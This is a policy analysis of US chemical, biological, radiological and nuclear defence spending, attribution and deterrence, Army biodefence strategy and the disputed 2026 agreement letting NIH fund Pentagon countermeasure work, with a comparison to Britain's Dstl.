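The programme's purpose is narrower than protecting the public. In the U.S. Army's *U.S. Military Races to Create Protective Troop “Shield” Against Chemical Weapons*, Amy Sands, who helps manage the medical work, describes the aim for troops as "keeping them in the fight". Her office is concentrating on a drug that soldiers would take before a nerve-agent attack. A treatment that saved a soldier's life but required a month in hospital would be much less useful to a commander than to a civilian doctor.

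Other purchases serve the same purpose. HigherGov's *Chemical Biological Situational Awareness*, a summary of budget documents, lists portable detectors for the Army, Navy and Marine Corps that collect airborne biological agents, and automatic detectors for destroyers and amphibious ships. A separate Army budget line pays for field hospitals protected against chemical and biological agents, according to HigherGov's *CBRN Defense*.

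The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Pentagon's official table of research spending, gives these figures for the joint programme. They exclude the cost of buying finished equipment.

| Stage of work | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $28 million | $27 million |
| Applied research | $204 million | $207 million |
| Advanced technology | $241 million | $310 million |
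| Prototypes | $267 million | $391 million |
| Final development | $232 million | $262 million |
| Upgrades to equipment in use | $77 million | $83 million |
| Laboratories and management | $69 million | $89 million |
| Total | $1,118 million | $1,370 million |

The request is 23% above the 2026 level. More than three-quarters of the increase is for advanced technology and prototypes, so the Pentagon mainly wants to turn existing research into equipment. Basic research, which might produce new ways to stop unfamiliar viruses, would get slightly less.

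### Which measures carry over

The most practical reason for grouping the hazards is that some equipment works against several of them.

| Measure | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | Yes, with a cartridge that absorbs the gas | Yes, with a particle filter | Yes, against dust | Partly, against fallout dust only |
| Sensors | Yes, often within minutes | Partly, because confirmation usually needs a laboratory | Yes, almost at once | Yes, for fallout, with the same radiation detectors |
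| Decontamination | Yes, and it is urgent | Partly, mainly for spores on skin and surfaces | Yes, though it moves the material without destroying it | Partly, for fallout |
| Sealed, filtered shelters | Yes | Yes, if nobody inside is infected | Yes, against dust | Partly, because fallout also requires thick walls |
| Antidotes and drugs | Yes, such as atropine for nerve agents | Yes, such as antibiotics, but different ones | Partly, for some radioactive materials | Partly, for radiation sickness |
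| Vaccines | No | Yes | No | No |
| Outbreak tracing | No | Yes, for contagious diseases | No | No |

The defences in the first four rows are the most useful across different threats. A mask with both a particle filter and the right gas cartridge protects its wearer's lungs from nerve agent, anthrax and radioactive dust, and a team that can wash one of these off a vehicle needs only some extra training to wash off the others. Drugs for different threats share a budget heading and some stores, but atropine, which treats nerve agent poisoning, does not treat anthrax.

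Civilians benefit from some of this work. According to HigherGov's *Chemical and Biological Defense Program*, the Army's laboratory in Maryland exposes respirators to real chemical agents for the federal scheme that certifies them, and both firefighters and soldiers rely on that certificate. Few civilian laboratories could do such tests. In July, CPE CBRND, the Army-led office that develops and buys the programme's equipment, reported that National Guard teams had used its early-warning equipment at World Cup stadiums. The programme also benefits from civilian work. During one outbreak, the same office, then called JPEO-CBRND, obtained the pathogen's genome and checked whether its existing detection products would detect it.

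### Contagion

A cloud of nerve agent harms the people it reaches and thins out as it drifts. Soldiers can put on their masks, mark the contaminated area and leave. Anthrax also harms mainly the people exposed to the release, because it hardly ever spreads from person to person. But if 100 people catch a virus that each patient passes to two others, the tenth round of infection brings about 100,000 new cases, nearly all among people who were nowhere near the release.

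Protecting the troops alone would barely slow such an outbreak. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty, or 0.4% of the population. If each patient infects 2.5 others on average and soldiers and civilians mix evenly, equipment that stopped every soldier from catching or spreading the disease would lower that average only to 2.49.

The awkward boundary between military defence and public health therefore falls within the biological part of CBRN. Military methods are fairly well suited to anthrax and botulinum toxin. Smallpox, pandemic flu or an engineered respiratory virus would require tests, contact tracing and vaccines for the whole population, which health agencies mostly provide.

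AI companies also use the CBRN label. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies set thresholds for models that could help people make CBRN weapons. But when Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it aimed them at biological weapons, which it thought accounted for most of the risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical dangers together and put nuclear and radiological ones in a separate category for further research. This division is more useful for AI because a chatbot can explain laboratory techniques but can't supply materials such as plutonium. If a company reports a single level of "CBRN risk", that level probably reflects mostly biological risk.

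### Intelligence, secrecy and treaties

To prepare for an enemy's weapons, defenders need to know what the enemy has made, and much of that knowledge comes from spies and defectors. Western governments learned how large the secret Soviet biological weapons programme was after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Defence ministries already have guarded laboratories and staff with security clearances to handle such information, while a health ministry would have to acquire both.

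However, secrecy prevents hospitals from preparing for agents that officials are not allowed to mention. It can also lead foreign governments to mistake defensive research for weapons work, since both can involve growing dangerous microbes and studying how they spread. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American officials had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts to learn whether terrorists could do the same. They had made only harmless microbes, but a rival government that discovered the site first might not have believed that.

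The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but permits work with dangerous agents for protection. It has no inspectors, so being open about defensive work is one of the few ways a government can reassure others. In *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats* (Vincent, 2026), US Army official Alison Tamasi says the Army's new biodefence strategy has no offensive side.

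The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does have inspectors and required members to destroy their stockpiles. The United States finished in 2023, so the Department of War's research spending on destroying chemical agents and munitions drops from $755 million in 2025 to $56 million in the 2027 request. A much smaller programme develops ways to disable and destroy chemical and biological weapons in line with both treaties, according to HigherGov's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Elimination Technology Improvement*. These duties keep weapons specialists employed whatever happens in public health. Natural outbreaks come under separate health agreements.

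### Tracing an attack to its author

Microbial forensics uses biological evidence to find out where an agent came from. Investigators read the genome of the attack strain and compare it with samples from laboratories that hold related strains. Bacteria pick up small mutations as they multiply, so two batches of the same strain can differ in ways that identify them.

The main test was the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters. Microbiologists noticed that a few colonies grown from the powder looked unusual, and traced the difference to particular mutations. They then tested about 1,000 samples of the same strain for four of these mutations. Eight samples had all four, and all eight came, directly or indirectly, from one flask at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist there, had sent the letters. He died in 2008, before prosecutors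 could charge him. In 2011 the National Academies found that the genetic evidence was consistent with an origin in the flask but could not prove it on its own.

If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history came from inside the biodefence programme. Investigators took almost seven years to name a suspect, even though the strain was well known and they had a large collection of samples to compare. *The Recent Rash of Biotechnology Risks*, published by INSS, an institute at the Pentagon's National Defense University, argues for portable sampling and analysis tools because delay and ambiguity help the attacker. It cites the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny as an example of how much can depend on the findings.

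A virus built from synthetic DNA could be even harder to trace. It may not descend from any laboratory's stored samples, and its genome may match only a published sequence that anyone could have downloaded. Investigators would then depend more on payments, messages and purchase records. The rule that DNA suppliers keep records for eight years could be a better forensic investment than another sequencing machine.

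### Making an attack not worth attempting

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat attribution as a form of deterrence, because a government can punish only an attacker it can identify. The other form, deterrence by denial, works by making the attack likely to fail. A simple calculation combines them:

attacker's expected gain = chance of success × value of success − cost of preparing − chance of identification × punishment

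Suppose a state values a successful attack at 100, would spend 10 preparing it and would lose 200 if its victim identified and punished it. With a 60% chance of success and a 20% chance of identification, the state expects to gain 10, so it attacks. Masks and vaccines that cut its chance of success to 45% would turn the expected gain into an expected loss of 5. Better forensics could also deter it. If the chance of success stayed at 60% but the chance of identification rose to 30%, the state would expect to lose 10.

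Terrorists who don't fear punishment would attack in all three cases. To deter them, defenders would have to reduce the attackers' chance of success below 10%. Deterrence is therefore a weak reason to fund civilian defence against the lone attackers whom AI might help most.

Officials have made this reasoning central to recent plans. In 2023 remarks published by Joint Base San Antonio, Deborah Rosenblum, then the assistant secretary responsible, said that a force must be able to fight through biological threats to deter anyone. A 2026 framework from DTRA, the Pentagon's threat-reduction agency, has three parts: preparing for attacks and limiting their effects, keeping pathogens and expertise from adversaries, and identifying attackers so the government can hold them responsible. *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, published by DVIDS, the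 military's news service, describes the hope that adversaries will come to see biological weapons as futile.

It is very hard to tell whether any of this has prevented an attack. Iraq had chemical weapons in 1991 and did not use them against American troops, but the threat of retaliation, the speed of the war and the troops' protective equipment could each explain that. Deterrence by denial also conflicts with secrecy, because a defence deters only attackers who have heard of it and believe it works.

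### Faster contracts and an easier budget

Other Transaction Authority lets the Pentagon sign agreements that are exempt from many federal purchasing rules. Other agencies have versions of this authority, but the military has used it on a large scale. In July 2020, the Army used an existing agreement with a consortium of CBRN companies to order 100 million doses of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for $1.95 billion. The military had set up that arrangement for a different kind of emergency.

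The Army is now using the same power for a biotechnology accelerator called VEDDER. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army launches $95 million biotech accelerator* (2026) describes the June plan, under which non-profits would find and fund small companies with promising CBRN technology. The Army may sign as many as three agreements. Each would start at no more than $8 million and could grow to at most $95 million over five years as the non-profit meets its milestones, so the limit for the whole scheme is $285 million. The Army's target date for the awards was 4 September.

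More than 70% of the smaller deals should go to companies that have never worked on a major Pentagon contract, and the non-profits should sign each deal within 10 to 15 days of choosing a company. That speed could keep a start-up from running out of cash while it waits, though any new drug would still have to go through trials. The companies may sell the same products to civilians, who could benefit if the scheme produces a cheap detector or a broad-spectrum drug. The Army has suggested, but not committed to, a later production contract of around $500 million over ten years.

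Money for defence is also easier to get. Congress has passed a defence policy bill every year for more than six decades, and few members want to vote against protecting soldiers from nerve gas. The Pentagon's size helps too. The programme's requested increase of $252 million is nearly six times BARDA's whole 2026 budget line for threat-agnostic development, but less than a thousandth of the Pentagon's $344 billion research request.

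The advantage is limited because CBRN defence must compete with weapons for Pentagon funding. The department's total research request is 63% above the 2026 level, so the programme's share would fall from 0.53% to 0.40% even though its own funding would rise. The request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone is about 40 times the programme's.

### The Army's strategy and Mauroni's objection

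Pentagon policy has been moving towards natural disease for some years. In November 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told the department to prepare for natural and accidental outbreaks as well as attacks. According to another article from Joint Base San Antonio, a later plan for medical countermeasures moved away from the "one bug, one drug" approach because new technology had made the number of possible threats almost unlimited. The Department of Defense's *2023 Biodefense Posture Review* drew on the pandemic for reforms meant to last until 2035. The Chemical and Biological Defense Program's 2024 strategy put more emphasis on deterring China and Russia, as Executive Gov's *DOD Issues Strategy for Chemical, Biological Defense Program* reported.

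The Army's new biodefence strategy, released in September 2026, aims for it to be able to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment" by 2035 (quoted in Tucker, 2026, *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it*). Tamasi told Vincent that the strategy turns biodefence from a local medical or chemical speciality into a priority for the whole Army. The Army also wants to combine medical, environmental, logistics and intelligence data and use AI to look for early signs of an outbreak, with a person checking the results. In the strategy's foreword, former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll wrote that AI and biotechnology were making biological weapons much easier to engineer, and that adversaries saw them as a way to paralyse mobilisation.

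Al Mauroni, a former Army chemical officer who writes about weapons of mass destruction, thinks the strategy confuses military CBRN defence with pandemic preparedness. CBRN defence protects a force from weapons in a particular place, while pandemic preparedness protects a population from disease, which other agencies already do. In *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense*, Mauroni (2026) noted that press reports illustrated the strategy with soldiers in gas masks although it was about pandemic preparedness. He complains that people who propose new biodefence plans ignore how the government divides this work in practice. He also doubts that Army leaders will spend much time or money on the strategy, however enthusiastic the medical staff are.

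In an interview that Mauroni quotes, Lieutenant Colonel David Kingery, who led the work on the strategy, answered for the Army that a pandemic must not stop it from sending its forces where they need to fight. COVID-19 showed the danger in March 2020, when it spread through the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*, infecting more than 1,200 of its roughly 4,800 crew and keeping it out of action in Guam for about two months. Colonel Dennis Ruffolo, a senior Army medical official, adds that collecting and analysing samples would be harder in a crisis or a war.

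Kingery is right that the Army needs a plan for outbreaks, but this doesn't settle who should develop the vaccine. The carrier's crew needed tests, isolation, better ventilation and eventually the same vaccine as everyone else. A military programme that spends its limited money on pandemic flu has less for nerve-agent drugs and detectors on ships, which no health agency will buy for it. This trade-off is more pressing under September's agreement for the NIH to transfer money to the Pentagon for countermeasures, reported in *DOW, NIH Ink Agreement to Advance Medical Countermeasures Development* (Edwards, 2026).

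Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, also argues for joint planning, describing a war game in May at the National Defense University that considered military logistics and health security together. It argues that supplying a war in Europe or the Pacific requires the same logistics system as delivering medicines and evacuating patients in a biological emergency. Sharing that system saves money in peacetime. But if an outbreak and a war coincided, both would need the same aircraft, drivers and warehouses, so planners should decide beforehand which deliveries go first.

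### Britain's Dstl

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does its chemical and biological work at Porton Down in Wiltshire, where the army began studying gas in 1916. Dstl belongs to the Ministry of Defence but advises the whole government, including the police. It mainly provides expertise, whereas the American programme also develops equipment and supplies it to a very large force.

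In March 2018 Dstl identified the nerve agent that had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, and international inspectors later confirmed the result. Dstl's chief executive said his scientists had not established where the poison was made, and the government also relied on intelligence when it blamed Russia. Cleaning up the contaminated sites took almost a year. All of this work was close to what military CBRN specialists train for, although the victims were civilians.

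During COVID-19, Dstl studied how long the virus survived outside the body, while health agencies ran the response. The civilian UK Health Security Agency has its own laboratories beside Dstl's at Porton Down, under a different ministry and budget. Scientists can therefore share dangerous samples and specialist skills without making the defence ministry responsible for flu pandemics.

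## Moving NIH money to the Pentagon's CBRN programme: the agreement of 2026

An American agreement of August 2026 allows the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to pay the Pentagon office in charge of chemical and biological defence to develop treatments, tests and protective equipment. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya and Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary who runs the Pentagon office, signed it early that month, ExecutiveGov reported. At Porton Down, by contrast, military and civilian scientists work side by side on separate budgets.

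Congress learned of the agreement about a month later. NIH officials disclosed it only after Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee pressed them, according to the committee Democrats' *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds* (2026). Rosa DeLauro, the committee's senior Democrat, revealed the agreement on 3 September and demanded its immediate termination. The Pentagon published the text the next day.

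### What the agreement allows

The published text, NIH's *Interagency Agreement*, covers pandemic flu, emerging infectious diseases and all four CBRN hazards. Work under it would go through five steps:

1. NIH and the Pentagon agree on a joint research agenda.
2. They describe a particular piece of work and estimate its cost.
3. NIH places an order on a Treasury form, which transfers the money.
4. The Pentagon awards contracts or grants to companies and laboratories.
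5. The Pentagon supervises the work, while an NIH team attends project meetings and reviews the results.

The Pentagon cannot buy anything for NIH until it receives the order, so NIH controls whether money moves. The agreement itself neither commits a sum nor sets a maximum. NIH must pay for the projects and for the Pentagon staff who manage them. The agreement runs until 30 September 2036, and either side can leave with 180 days' notice.

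The agreement lists therapeutics, diagnostics and protective equipment. It doesn't list vaccines, but a clause on "other medical countermeasures" probably allows them. Including protective equipment could benefit civilians. If staff at Blueprint Biosecurity are right that no federal research budget is dedicated to better respirators, an NIH order could fill that gap.

NIH has the final say over what a product must do for civilians, and the Pentagon has the final say over what it must do for troops. This works when only one group needs the product, such as a detector for warships, but many drugs would serve both. The Army might want a pill that healthy adults can take before an attack and that survives months in a hot vehicle. A health agency would care more about whether the pill is safe for children, pregnant women and old people on other medicines. Testing for both sets of requirements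 costs extra, and the agreement has no rule for choosing between them if the money covers only one. It refers disputes to a Treasury manual on accounting between agencies, which gives little guidance on medical questions.

### How one agency can pay another

An appropriation limits how much an agency may spend, on what, and by when. The House's 2027 health spending bill assigns money to named departments for the year ending 30 September 2027. Officials cannot move the money elsewhere unless a law lets them. Some appropriations permit small transfers. The Department of Labor, for example, proposes a rule for 2027 that would let it shift up to 1% of its discretionary money between programmes. No programme could grow by more than 3% this way, and the department could not use the money to start a new one.

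The NIH agreement relies mainly on a different law, the Economy Act of 1932, which lets one agency buy goods or services from another. The buyer must decide that the order is in the government's interest and that a private company could not supply the same thing as conveniently or cheaply. The seller may do the work itself or hire a contractor, and it charges what the work costs.

The Pentagon can use money from NIH only for the purposes Congress approved for NIH, and must commit it to contracts by the original deadline. NIH could pay the Pentagon to arrange tests of a flu drug, for example, but not to buy missiles. If NIH places a $50 million order in August with money that expires on 30 September, and the Pentagon signs contracts for only $35 million by then, it cannot use the other $15 million for new contracts in October.

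Since the Pentagon would mostly hire private companies and laboratories, NIH has to explain why it should not hire them directly. It has a good reason for a nerve-agent antidote, because Army laboratories can work with the nerve agent itself. The reason is less obvious for a flu antiviral, because NIH has its own contracting staff, and BARDA, which is in the same department, already pays companies to take such drugs through late-stage development.

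Another difficulty is that the health laws cited in the agreement may not cover every order placed under it. One authorises research on viruses that could cause a pandemic, but only "discovery and preclinical development", which comes before trials in people. The agreement's stated purpose is "advanced development", which normally includes those trials. The other law covers research on infectious and immune diseases more broadly and could support a trial. Neither passage quoted in the agreement mentions chemical or nuclear hazards, so NIH would need some other authority for that work. NIH has promised to check that each order fits its legal powers, and the check would matter most for orders like these.

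Donovan (2026), a former official at the State Department and the White House science office, goes much further in *Inside the DoW's Raid on NIH Funds*, calling the arrangement unconstitutional because it supports a military office that Congress chose not to expand. He also argues that the text identifies no NIH need that the Pentagon would meet, but this overlooks the clause that lets the Pentagon acquire only what NIH has identified as necessary. His argument would be much stronger against a particular order. If NIH paid for a product designed only for troops, to requirements that the Pentagon alone controlled, it would be hard to describe that as NIH buying something for itself.

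### The sums in dispute

DeLauro and Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, refer to billions of dollars. According to *House Democrat Says the Pentagon Sought NIH Funds for Defense Use* (Gould, 2026), it was unclear when the story broke how much the Pentagon wanted or what it would buy. Press reports mention $1.9 billion, later reduced to about $700 million. Neither figure appears in the agreement or in the statements from members of Congress, so both remain unconfirmed.

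The likeliest source of the money is the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the NIH institute named in the agreement's title.

| Budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| NIAID, 2026 | $6.55 billion |
| NIAID, president's request for 2027 | $4.75 billion |
| NIAID, House committee's bill for 2027 | $6.6 billion |
| Pentagon's chemical and biological defence research, 2026 | $1.12 billion |

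Moving a tenth of NIAID's 2026 budget to the Pentagon programme would increase the programme's research money by about 58%. The unconfirmed figures amount to 29% and 11% of NIAID's budget. Even losing 11% would be a serious loss to the institute's other research unless the money paid for work NIAID was going to fund anyway.

Donovan points out that the body of the agreement refers to NIH as a whole, and that Bhattacharya, not NIAID's acting director, signed it. He calculates that, in the most extreme case, almost half a trillion dollars could move over ten years. That would mean closing nearly everything else at NIH, so the figure is useful only as a reminder that the agreement sets no limit on the amount.

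The 2027 budget may have been one motive for the agreement. The president asked Congress to cut NIAID by 27%, but the House committee's bill gives the institute $19 million more than in 2026, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 28 in June. A Senate version and negotiations are still to follow. If Congress keeps money in NIAID that the administration did not ask for, the agreement gives officials another way to use some of it. Nothing public shows that they signed it for that reason.

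### Diversion or cooperation?

DeLauro objects that Congress provided this money for research on diseases such as flu, malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, and that the Pentagon already has its own programmes for CBRN countermeasures. She links the agreement to the cost of the war with Iran. Senator Patty Murray warns in her office's *Senator Murray on Pentagon Efforts to Rob NIH Funding* that a "substantial portion" of NIAID's budget could go to Pentagon priorities. She thinks Congress should consider this when it writes the yearly budget.

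Tom Cole, the Republican chair of the House Appropriations Committee, replied on 4 September that "not one dollar has been transferred". In the committee's *Cole Corrects Democrat Falsehoods on Interagency Transfers* (2026), he described the agreement as routine cooperation that would keep the two agencies from duplicating each other's work. According to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers criticize deal that would send NIH funds to Department of Defense*, Bhattacharya wrote that NIAID would lead and that all the work would be "100% aligned with our public health mission".

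Cole was describing what had happened so far, so he and DeLauro could both be right about what the agreement permits and how it had been used. Most of NIH's money for 2026 expired less than four weeks after his statement, so the larger sums at stake are for 2027 and later. Cole also said Bhattacharya had assured him that no money would leave basic medical research for "unrelated efforts" at the Pentagon. Under that assurance, NIH could still cancel a malaria grant and spend the money on a military contract for a flu drug, because a flu drug is related to NIH's mission.

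The link to the Iran war is the weakest part of DeLauro's case, because Kadlec's office could not lawfully use an NIH order to replace missiles. The order would free up Pentagon money only if it paid for countermeasures that the Pentagon would otherwise have bought. Murray's point about the yearly budget is harder to answer. Congress sets separate amounts for NIAID and the Pentagon's programme, and a large enough order would change the balance between them without a vote.

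The orders would settle much of this argument, because they would show the product, the price and the account the money came from. Donovan noted on 10 September that the government had not released any orders, if they existed. An older staff guide, NIAID's *Inter- and Intra-Agency Agreements SOP*, told programme officers to include a project's objective and scope in the draft agreement. The 2026 text leaves those details to the order forms. This is reasonable for ten years of work, provided somebody outside the two agencies can read the forms.

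### NIH steps back from biodefence

Six months before he signed, Bhattacharya had announced a "complete transformation" of NIAID, away from its traditional priorities of HIV, biodefence and pandemic preparedness. The institute would concentrate on basic immunology and infections that already affect Americans, according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. Managers told staff to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's website.

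A fair argument for this change is that existing diseases are certain to make people ill this year, while researchers who try to predict the next pandemic may prepare for the wrong virus. But the change affects a large share of NIAID's work. About a third of its budget, roughly $2.2 billion, supports research on dangerous pathogens, emerging diseases, and radiation and chemical threats, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. Companies have little reason to replace that money, just as they have little reason to develop smallpox drugs on their own.

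The agreement could preserve some of this research by giving it to a department that still wants it. It could also make NIH's withdrawal easier, since officials could point to the Pentagon when asked who is preparing for the next pandemic. In either case, NIH would need people who understand the work, because it has to set the requirements for civilian products, judge cost estimates and review the contractors' results. CIDRAP reports that NIH has lost about a fifth of its workforce since January 2025. If the biodefence specialists also leave, NIH will keep its final say over civilian products but have few people able to challenge the Pentagon's proposals.

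### Fewer people to settle the argument

The White House would normally help settle a disagreement between two departments over priorities. At the end of the Biden administration, it had as many as 30 people working on biosecurity. The team shrank quickly after President Trump returned, and at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity, former officials told *The Washington Post* in an investigation reprinted by *The Philadelphia Inquirer* as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. Those who filled in at various times included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little expertise in the subject.

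The administration also closed the National Security Council's health security unit and broke up the parts of the intelligence director's office and the Department of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats. It removed all the staff of the White House pandemic office, then revived the office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa.

The four former officials who described the loss of staff spoke anonymously, but three had worked for both Biden and Trump. A White House official who replied to the investigation did not address the questions about staffing, and said the commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing". The stricter DNA screening policy of November supports that reply, though one would expect a long delay like the policy's from a depleted staff.

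The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year back. Paul Friedrichs, who ran the pandemic office under Biden, said the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. He is defending his own office, but the administration's decision to revive it during an outbreak suggests that they came to need it too.

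### When the Pentagon does the buying

The main practical argument for the agreement is speed. NIH usually takes most of a year to review a grant application and make an award, while the Army wants its biotechnology accelerator to sign deals within 15 days of choosing a company. In an outbreak, saving those months could determine whether a treatment arrives in time. The savings matter less for routine research. If a drug takes eight years to develop, signing its contract eight months sooner shortens the wait by only about 8%. Part of the time saved also comes from skipping the outside review that helps NIH reject weak proposals.

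The Army's order of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 showed that military contracting can serve civilians well. The two departments wanted the same vaccine immediately, but their aims are more likely to diverge over ten years without an emergency. For example, an antiviral tested only on healthy young adults might be approved for soldiers years before doctors could safely give it to children. Under the agreement, products "may be distributed" to states, local governments and private organisations, which permits civilian access but doesn't guarantee it.

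The agreement could also make research less open. NIH makes public what it funds, and its researchers usually publish their results. Donovan notes that the Pentagon often classifies its work or restricts access to it. NIH would have access to all the technical and business documents, but a university researcher might never learn that a similar drug had already failed.

Military and civilian agencies have shared this kind of work before, sometimes with the civilians in charge. In 2002 the Army agreed to hand oversight and management of its HIV research to NIAID (2002). HIV threatened far more civilians than soldiers, so it made sense for the health agency to lead. By the same reasoning, NIH would lead on pandemic flu and the Pentagon on nerve agents.

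Congress could write that division into a spending law, along with a yearly limit and a requirement to publish each order. A 1% limit, like the one proposed for the Department of Labor, would allow about $65 million a year to move from NIAID. That could pay for a respirator programme and some early drug development. Officials who wanted more would have to ask Congress for it.
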